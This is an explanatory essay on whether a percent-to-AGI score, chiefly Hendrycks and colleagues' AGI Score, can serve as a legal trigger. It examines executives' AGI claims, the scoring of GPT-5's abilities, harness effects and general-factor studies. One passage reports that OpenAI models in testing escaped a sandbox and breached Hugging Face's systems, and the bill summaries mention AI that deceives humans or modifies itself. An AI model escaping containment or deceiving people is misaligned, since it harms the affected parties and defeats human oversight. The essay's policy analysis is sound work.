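# Using a single "percent to AGI" score as a legal or policy trigger

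## What a percent-to-AGI score is and what a legal trigger requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do, rather than one speciality such as chess or translation. In September 2026 two of the industry's best-known executives said it had arrived. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans,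 but Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

People disagree about when AGI arrives as well as how to define it. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was here, but Fridman had asked whether AI could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Brockman suggested in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. This disagreement matters much more in a law than in a headline. If a law's duties began "when a developer builds AGI", a court would have to pick one of these moments, and the developer would have a strong incentive to argue for a later one.

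Several research groups have tried to replace announcements of AGI with a number. The best-known attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's AGI Score runs from 0% to 100% and adds up ten broad abilities, or domains, worth ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

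The AGI Score is a composite score, which combines results from several tests or domains into one number. That number does not show how much results vary between domains. GPT-5 scored all ten points in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Researchers call this mix of very high and very low scores a jagged profile. Anyone who takes GPT-5's overall score of 57% to mean that it is somewhat over half as able as a person will therefore underestimate its ability to do calculus and overestimate its ability to remember yesterday's conversation.

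### Describing a system and attaching duties to it

A trigger is a measurable condition that brings a legal or policy duty into force once a case meets it. A trigger with one exact cut-off, so that every case is either over it or not, is a bright line. The drink-driving limit is a familiar example. A breath test estimates a driver's blood alcohol, but the legislature decides what level makes driving an offence. Alcohol affects drivers the same way in every state, yet most US states set the limit at 0.08% and Utah sets it at 0.05%.

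An AGI Score likewise can't determine where a legal rule should apply. GPT-5 scored 57%, but whether safety duties should begin at 57%, 80% or 100% is a judgement about how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. Musser makes a similar point about the term "AGI" in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. By some older definitions AI reached AGI several years ago, and by others it still lacks essential faculties, so anyone who draws a precise line is choosing where to put it.

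Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also decides when regulation can start. The paper uses five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on human psychological testing, levels of capability and how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve little weight now. But the families measure different quantities, so better testing will not make them converge. A legislature that adopts one of these definitions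 should know who wrote it, who profits from a given result, who certifies the result and who may revise the standard.

Microsoft and OpenAI, two well-advised companies with a great deal of money at stake, tried an AGI trigger in a private contract and later dropped it. Some of Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology originally ran until AGI. In October 2025 the companies revised the terms so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to OpenAI's announcement. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to the text that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. By September 2026 the companies had abandoned the trigger. Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual matter but a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler,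 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as a sign that the term now served marketing.

### The case for a number

As of December 2026, no known law, bill or treaty draft used a percent-to-AGI score. One could have gone unnoticed, since the US Congress alone had dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

Rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and California's frontier-AI law, rely mainly on the computing power used to train a model. Bills that aim at human-level AI set their thresholds in words. The closest to an AGI trigger is a proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, and on systems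 able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. An earlier Senate bill uses similar language. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes its programme to assess systems that, among other things, match or exceed human cognition across most domains.

Phrases like these already call for a comparison between a machine and a person over many abilities. They leave open which person, how many domains make a broad range, and how close counts as a match. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe the Sanders–Casar bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognition, but the sponsors' summary has "match or exceed". On the AGI Score, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult,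 the ban would start at 100% under the sponsors' wording and somewhere beyond the end of the scale under the other. Because the bill carries prison terms, a prosecutor needs to know which threshold applies, and a published score with a stated cut-off would settle this.

Outsiders can also check a score of this kind and use it to compare models from different companies. Hendrycks and colleagues specify types of task rather than a secret exam, so anyone, including a regulator, a rival or a newspaper, can test a model on such tasks by hand. A company whose model scores 57% can also prepare for a legal threshold of 80% before reaching it.

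Breadth is harder to measure with any single test. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, whereas Musser observes that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. When ten domains have equal weight, perfect mathematics adds only ten points, so a developer cannot reach a high total with a system that excels in only one domain.

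A score also doesn't depend on a company announcing AGI. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Huang credited Astra's success to training on 100,000 of Nvidia's own Grace Blackwell chips. That makes his declaration hard to tell from an advertisement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. A company can gain from announcing AGI in a sales pitch but would lose by admitting to it if the law then imposed heavy duties, so its statements would be of little use to a regulator in either case.

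### What a score must do before a law can rest on it

A measure that is useful to researchers can still make a bad legal trigger. A legislature needs six things from a trigger, and events in the months around Astra's launch illustrate most of them.

- **The score must measure what it claims to measure.** ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. It has "AGI" in its name, and Astra has come close to full marks on it. Yet ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, warns that mastery of it would not prove AGI, as the AGI Society notes. The AGI Score makes a larger claim, about general ability as a whole, and so needs more evidence: that its ten domains suit a machine as well as a person, and that their sum means something.

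- **Different scorers must get the same result.** Astra's near-perfect mark came from one particular harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its memory, tools and number of attempts. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls. A line at 80% would have had the same model on both sides of it. The choice of what to count matters as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test takes account of how many actions a model needs, and not only whether it finishes.

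- **The score must be available before the duty is needed.** Scorers need a working model, and a working model can do damage before anyone outside the company has seen it. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, an episode that Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) recalls. A duty that began with a score published after release would have come too late. Scores can also move fast between tests: every frontier model that ARC Prize tried at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 got less than 1%.

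- **The companies that the rule binds must not be able to move the number.** Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some edits favoured a competitor, and plain error may explain a good part of this. Still, a developer's own launch post is poor evidence for a court. At a launch the temptation is to make a model look strong. Under a law it would be to make the model look weak, for instance by testing it without its memory tools.

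- **The number must keep its meaning over time.** A statute can last for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid a fixed set of questions and let scorers bring in the best evaluations available at the time. This makes the score harder to outgrow, but it also means that 80% on the tests of 2030 may not be the same achievement as 80% on those of 2025.

- **The score must track the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.** Hendrycks and colleagues state that theirs measures cognitive abilities and does not directly predict automation or economic effects. A rule about job losses would need separate evidence of a link, and so would a rule about weapons. The Sanders–Casar bill does not rely on the human comparison alone. It also bans what it calls precursor characteristics, which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans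 or to modify its own functions.

When a score is a poor measure of the danger, a rule based on it produces both false positives (systems that cross the line without posing the danger) and false negatives (dangerous systems that stay below it). Suppose a law imposes strict security duties at an AGI Score of 80% to prevent cyberattacks. Model A, which works only with text, earns the full 10 points each in general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and 20 points from the other six domains together. Its total is 60%, so the duties don't apply, even if it can break into well-defended networks. Model B earns eight points in each of the ten domains and reaches 80%, so its developer must meet every duty, even though the model is no better at hacking than an educated adult.

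Model A's hacking skill is plausible. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Axios explains that rating as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. None of the ten domains in the AGI Score tests for this ability.

Lowering the threshold to 60% would cover Model A, but also many harmless systems that now score between 60% and 80%. How low a legislature should set the threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. If a developer only has to file a report, false positives impose little burden and a low threshold makes sense. If the consequence is a ban with prison terms, each false positive imposes a heavy burden, and the legislature would do better to look for a measure more closely tied to the harm it wants to prevent.

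## Scoring a model under the 2025 definition, step by step

GPT-5's 57% is the sum of its scores on 47 abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each of their ten domains into these narrower abilities and give each one a fixed number of points. GPT-5 earned full marks on 21, no points on 18 and partial credit on the other eight. A legislature that writes a percentage into law also adopts all 47 tests, some of which are odd.

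The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Someone who scores high on one vocabulary test will probably score high on another, but vocabulary scores are less closely related to scores on a test of mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists infer that the two vocabulary tests draw on a shared ability.

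CHC theory sorts the results of more than a century of such work into three levels. Narrow abilities, such as memory span or induction, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as working memory or fluid reasoning, group the narrow ones. A general factor at the top accounts for why people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Since the 1990s and 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time have followed CHC designs, openly or not. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the best-validated model of human cognition, though they also refer readers to its critics. Whether a pattern in people's scores carries over to machines is a separate question.

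The AGI Score takes its domains from the middle level of CHC theory and most of its tasks from the bottom level. It does not always match the theory closely. Speed, for example, is one domain in the score but draws on three broad abilities in CHC. Some items are included because the test-taker is a machine. Avoiding hallucination is worth four points and the quality of a synthetic voice is worth three, and the appendices list no corresponding CHC ability for either. Each domain is worth ten points because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to reward breadth and did not claim to know which abilities matter most in an AI system.

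### Where GPT-5 gained its 30 points

| Domain | Abilities and points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
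| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, across senses 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative 4, meaningful 3, verbatim 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucination 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
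| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, phonetic coding 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute the gain mainly to image support, audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). Khoja also co-authored the definition. Their list omits the largest single gain, seven points in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 scored zero.

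In mathematics, GPT-4 had full marks for arithmetic and half marks for algebra and probability, but none for geometry or calculus. In reading and writing, it had trouble with the letters inside words, long documents and careful proofreading. GPT-5 fixed all of these weaknesses. Its larger context window raised the marks for reading whole documents but not those for working memory, where both models had full marks for text.

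Twelve of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and audio: six in auditory processing, four in visual processing and two for working-memory tasks that involve images or a mix of senses. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no credit for these abilities. This should worry anyone drafting a trigger, because a developer can lower a model's score by switching images and audio off. A text-only version of GPT-5 would score at most 45%, even though it would be just as good at calculus.

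### What earns a point

Many abilities have a numerical pass mark on a public benchmark. Others are assessed with school exams, clinical tests or a few sample tasks. The conditions below illustrate the range.

| Ability | Points | Pass condition | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2 | Above 85% on PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) and above 80% on a test of commonsense morality, with no search tools | 2 |
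| Science | 2 | The top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry, biology) on Advanced Placement exams, which US school students take for college credit | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems | 2 |
| Speech recognition | 4 | Fewer than 5.83% of words wrong on clean recordings (2 points) and fewer than 12.69% on harder ones (2 more) | 4 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 4 | Wrong answers on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, with no search tools | 0 |
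| Visual reasoning | 2 | Above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which cover spatial puzzles, mental folding, charts, physical actions and clock faces | 0 |
| Recalling a set | 1 | At least 90% of a list of 10–20 words, with few wrong additions, after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 |
| Simple reaction time | 1 | At least as fast as the average well-educated adult | 0 |

Several of these conditions are all-or-nothing, so a model can improve a lot without its score changing. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, according to Khoja and Hiscott. If OpenAI had cut that to 6%, users would have noticed a far more reliable product, but the AGI Score would have stayed at 57%. A further cut to 4% would have raised the score to 61%. If the legal threshold were 60%, that small improvement would have triggered the duties.

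Vision has the same problem. On part of SPACE, one of the five visual-reasoning benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, and the average person scored 88.9%. The pass mark is 80%, so GPT-5's large improvement added no points. For visual perception, a model gets two points if it is proficient at any one of five tasks and four points only if it is proficient at all five. GPT-5 got two. One of the tasks is to judge whether a video is physically plausible. The pass mark on that task's benchmark is 85%, and Khoja and Hiscott reported that the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance.

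In science, a model with top grades in physics and chemistry gets both points even if it knows no biology, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for appreciable knowledge rather than coverage of every subject. This is a reasonable way to describe an educated person, but it means that full marks in science don't show whether a model knows biology, which a safety regulator might care about.

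Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks, and they usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model can do the task. For some abilities, including arithmetic and deduction, a high enough benchmark result is sufficient, but only if the model also passes checks for memorisation and robustness, because companies may train on questions very like the ones in the test. They suggest rephrasing the questions, or using similar ones that the model is unlikely to have seen, to see whether it still does well. For abilities such as natural-sounding speech, there is no pass mark, and the grader decides after listening to the model say a few sentences.

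The rules on tools vary too. Search is off for the commonsense and hallucination tests but on for current affairs, where a question might be who the US president is. In the speed tests, the time a model spends "thinking" before it answers counts against it. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which chooses how long to think, and Khoja and Hiscott note that it sometimes thought at length about simple tasks. A setting that encouraged more thinking could plausibly raise the reasoning scores and lower the speed scores, so a statute would have to specify which setting to use.

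### On-the-spot reasoning, from puzzle to points

On-the-spot reasoning is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines. This domain is a useful example because its ten points are spread over five quite different kinds of test.

Deduction is worth two points, and a model earns both if it gets 86% on the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues give that score as the human level. A typical question gives a few facts about whether a man drove, went to the gym or visited his teacher, and asks which conclusion must be true. GPT-5 earned both points.

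Induction, the discovery of a rule from examples, is worth four points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern is missing from a grid. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of these puzzles, each with a visual and a verbal version. For each version, they compare the model with a human population and average its percentile over the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns nothing, an average from the 50th up to the 90th earns one point, and an average at the 90th or above earns two. Because the sets are private, developers will find it hard to train on them, but an outside grader would have to borrow them or use other puzzles that may not be equally difficult.

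GPT-5 earned two of the four points. The paper doesn't break this down, but the results in Khoja and Hiscott suggest an explanation. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they read a description of the puzzles than when they saw the pictures. They did better than most people on the text and worse than most people on the images. That would fit two points for the verbal version and none for the visual one. Khoja and Hiscott think the models struggle with perception, not reasoning. They cite an engineer who enlarged some visual logic puzzles without changing the logic and found that models did much worse. If they are right, GPT-5 lost points under both "reasoning" and visual processing for the same weakness in visual perception.

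Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, is worth two points. One test question is whether a shopper who picks up a tin of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside have gone mouldy. A model needs at least 87.5% on one benchmark and 85.4% on another, both human-level results. GPT-5 got both points. It also got the single point for planning, which requires at least 90% on two benchmarks. One planning task is to schedule a 14-day trip to three cities, given the available flights and a date for meeting a friend.

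The last point is for adaptation, and GPT-5 missed it. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychologist asks someone to sort cards without telling them the rule. The person learns only whether each choice was right or wrong, and the rule then changes without warning. A model passes with fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5's marks were 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of seven.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the adaptation test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra later scored close to full marks. Astra's result therefore bears most directly on one of the 100 points in the score.

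### The ten points for remembering

Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. Four of its ten points are for associative memory, the ability to link previously unrelated things. Two of those four are for associations between names, faces, voices and facts, one is for sticking to a user's preferences, and one is for carrying out a procedure the user taught earlier. Three more points are for meaningful memory, one each for remembering the gist of a story, the gist of a film, and what happened in past conversations. The last three are for exact recall of a short sequence, a set and a design.

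To test story recall, a grader gives the model a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots. The model then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The grader then opens a new session, so that the model can't look back at the story in its context window, and asks about the plot, the characters' motives and the themes. GPT-5 failed because OpenAI had frozen its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release, so each session started afresh.

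Developers can work around this weakness with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One is to put a huge amount of material into the context window, as programmers do with whole codebases, but the researchers argue that this is expensive and breaks down on tasks that take days or weeks. Another is to let the model search a database of documents, which they say can't replace the kind of memory that learning requires. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

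Suppose a chatbot saves notes about its users and reads them at the start of every conversation. It might well remember a shopping list from last week. The testing rules ban external tools and give internet search as the example, but they don't say whether a built-in notes file is a tool or part of the system. If the legal line were at 80%, the developer of a model at 75% would have good reason to call the file a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues object to workarounds, which suggests they would agree with the developer. But a regulator who cares about what the product can do would probably want to count the notes.

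### What the score leaves out

The score covers only mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. A model can therefore reach 100% without being able to control a robot. The closest it comes to a physical task is moving a mouse pointer, which it can do with a virtual mouse.

Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude economic value from their definition, because a narrow product like the iPhone can make a fortune without being generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, reportedly once thought of AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. A score of 100% represents one exceptional person who has mastered everything on the test, rather than the combined knowledge of every expert. A college degree alone wouldn't be enough to reach it.

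The paper separately defines several dangerous kinds of AI, including systems that can create pandemic pathogens, run cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, keep themselves going indefinitely, or carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important systems like these could arrive before AGI and others after it, so they don't present a score of 100% as the point where these dangers begin.

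Aguilera Briones points out two further gaps in the definition. It omits autonomous agency, the capacity to pursue goals without step-by-step direction, and it doesn't specify whether a model that performs only when prompted can pass. In most of the sample tasks, a person asks and the model answers, so a model that never did anything unasked could probably earn nearly all the points. It would miss a few, such as the one for applying a user's preferences without a reminder. A law about systems that act on their own would need a different test.

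The sample questions are in English, and many assume an American education. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. A European or Asian regulator would have to do some of this work before adopting the score. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe their equal weights as only one of many possible choices.

Hendrycks and colleagues' most important warning is that the total score, which they provide for convenience, "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage. It would have full marks in every other domain and still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the cognitive profile, meaning the score in each domain, along with the total.

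A legislature could easily require the ten scores, since a grader has to work them out anyway. It might do better to ask for all 47 marks. In memory retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, and none of the four for avoiding hallucination. Each model's total of four out of ten looks like middling ability and doesn't show the zero for hallucination.

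### Scores for later models

As of December 2026, no AGI Score is known for any model after GPT-5. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In a note later added to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja reported being more confident in its forecast because of the latest models, but gave no new score.

A newer figure may exist on a dashboard that the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Hendrycks works, launched in late 2025. The center said in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that the dashboard would use the definition to track the industry's progress towards AGI, but gave no number. The dashboard's rankings of individual models can't substitute for an AGI Score because they use different tests. The text and vision rankings each average five benchmarks, and a risk index averages six tests of dangerous behaviour.

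If a law had set a threshold of 80% this year, nobody could have looked up whether GPT-6 Astra was above or below it. A regulator would have had to commission the scoring, find Raven's puzzles that the model had not seen, and give it 48 hours' worth of experience before testing what it remembered.

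## Checking whether one number can stand for general ability

If each of the ten domains can earn any whole number of points from 0 to 10, about 800 million different sets of scores add up to 57. GPT-5's scores are one of these sets. Another has full marks for long-term memory storage and none for mathematics. A regulator who sees only the total can't tell which set of scores produced it, so the total is much easier to defend if most of those combinations never occur in practice.

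People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite typical correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different mental tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The general factor, the single dimension that captures this overlap, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. The stronger this factor is, the more likely two test-takers with the same total are to have similar strengths and weaknesses, and the less it matters which tests went into the total. Ilić and Gignac argue that a reliable general factor in AI systems would justify giving them overall scores too.

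An uneven profile of abilities doesn't rule out a general factor. Even if every language model were far better at algebra than at remembering last week, a total score could still rank the models well, provided that those better at algebra were also better at everything else.

### Do AI systems have a general factor?

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded test results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies, so the researchers cut the sample to 591, partly by dropping models with very similar names. They chose 12 tests and sorted them into four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, well above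 the usual figure for people.

Ilić and Gignac did not find the layer of broad abilities. They first tried a statistical model with a general factor at the top and the four abilities beneath it. For two of the four, the estimated variation left over after the general factor was negative, which is impossible. They eventually got a model to fit by adjusting it after seeing the data. That version had the general factor and one extra factor for knowledge and reading combined.

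Poor tests may explain some of this. Two of the three reasoning tests were really mathematics problems, and two of the three reading tests were history exams. Knowledge and reading are also hard to separate in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. The AGI Score gives knowledge and reading ten points each, so if a single ability drives both, the score counts that ability twice.

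Later studies of newer models also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. The main dimension accounted for 79% of the variation across 96 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The pattern also extends beyond text. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), models' positions on the main dimension of 12 physical-AI benchmarks correlated at 0.95 with those on the main dimension of a set of general benchmarks. But general capability explained only about half of the agreement between individual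 physical benchmarks.

These correlations are real, but they need not come from a single underlying ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Language models have at least two equivalents of age, which are size and release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects model size, and found that a statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the data better. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date cut that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from about 75% to 60%.

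Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. With the best prediction methods, three factors did slightly better than one, but with other methods one factor did better. So one number captures most of the differences between current models but misses a little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a single scale, mentions a second dimension nicknamed "Claudiness", after the strong coding and weak vision and mathematics common in Anthropic's Claude models.

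Today's models improve at many things together because companies want them to. A law with a threshold at 80% would give a company a reason to build a model that improved only at profitable tasks and stayed poor at the rest. The general factor could then weaken, because it describes models that nobody designed to stay below a threshold.

The correlation between AI models' scores on different benchmarks may already be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) grouped models by release date and measured how much of the variation in their scores on four benchmarks a single dimension could capture. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would capture about 25%. It captured 92% for eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. By then companies had started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem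 at length before they answer, and Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension of variation.

But this result comes from only four models, and Krakauer presents it as preliminary. With four models and four benchmarks, the standard test for a second factor cannot be run. On a set of five benchmarks, the main dimension's share fell from 92% in one group of seven models to 77% in another group of seven, and no second factor passed the test in either group. When Krakauer pooled models from all periods on the four benchmarks, the main dimension's share stayed above 90% throughout.

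The fall may also have occurred because scores were nearing the maximum. The best models were passing 90% on one benchmark after another during these years. When scores bunch near the top, chance makes up more of the remaining differences and correlations shrink. Zhu's 79% comes from different benchmarks, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that a strong general factor remained after reasoning models arrived.

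None of these studies used the AGI Score's own domains. That would require all ten domain scores for dozens of models, but Hendrycks and colleagues published them for only two. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so those scores can't correlate with scores in any other domain. The 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study cover roughly four of the ten domains and leave out memory, hearing and speed. Evidence of a general factor would be most useful for those missing abilities, because a developer could easily neglect them without hurting a model's mathematics.

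### The dispute within psychology

Psychologists still argue about the theory behind the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to Canivez and Youngstrom's 2019 article, *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory: Empirical, Clinical, and Policy Implications*.

The number of broad abilities is not fixed. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 in a 2018 version of the theory, and researchers commonly study seven of them. The AGI Score uses ten. A committee that started from the same theory could reasonably have chosen a different list, which would have given GPT-5 a different score.

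Psychologists also disagree about what the general factor is. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which almost everyone accepts, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small processes, and that tests would correlate because they shared some of them. A more recent theory holds that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more facts and so understands harder books. All three theories predict that scores on different tests will correlate positively.

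A school can rank pupils without knowing why their abilities correlate, but a regulator of AI has more reason to care about the cause. If people's abilities correlate because each one helps the others grow during childhood, there is little reason to expect the same pattern in a product whose maker trains the language model, the image generator and the voice separately.

Other critics, including Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner, objected that a single factor hides useful information about separate abilities. That objection applies to any total score, and more strongly to machines if their abilities are more uneven than people's.

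### Four uses of one score

Even a strong general factor would give a legislature only part of the evidence it needs. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes four roles a score can play, each needing its own evidence. The examples here apply those roles to the AGI Score.

| Role | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 points under the published rules | Accurate grading and a record of the test conditions |
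| Measure | GPT-5 has 57% of the general ability of a well-educated adult | Evidence that the tests capture general ability and that their points mean the same amount |
| Predictor | Systems above 80% can do most office jobs unaided | Scores and job results for many separate systems |
| Decision input | Developers must notify the government at 80% | Evidence about the consequences, the alternatives and who bears the costs |

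A bill that required a licence at 80% "because such systems can replace most office workers" would use the score in all four roles. The general factor is mainly relevant to the second role. It does not show whether the score predicts job losses or cyberattacks.

Evidence for the third role is hard to collect. A researcher who tests one system on 400 office tasks has 400 results but only one AGI Score, so the data can't show whether systems with higher scores do better work. That would require testing many substantially different systems, not 20 versions of the same one.

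The second role raises a problem that Reynolds calls commensurability, which is whether a given difference means the same amount on every part of a score. In Reynolds's example, scores on a legal test and a quantitative test each rise by 0.05. Converting both tests to a scale from 0 to 1 makes the numbers match but doesn't show that the improvements are equally large.

The AGI Score gives many pairs of different abilities equal points. Simple reaction time and planning, for example, are worth one point each. The total counts these as equal amounts of general intelligence, but no experiment has shown that they are. Even if the units matched, it would still be an open question whether a gain in one domain should make up for a failure in another.

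Reynolds's main claim is that good evidence for each step in an argument doesn't amount to good evidence for the conclusion, because the steps may concern different systems, tasks or outcomes. Reynolds calls this non-composition. Suppose that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts in front of it, and that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. If the product also fails to find a decisive precedent for 20% of requests, and nobody checks for missing cases, one memo in five will be seriously wrong even though both of the original findings are true.

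Reynolds describes a similar case, in which sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Researchers who tested two of the leading tools found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

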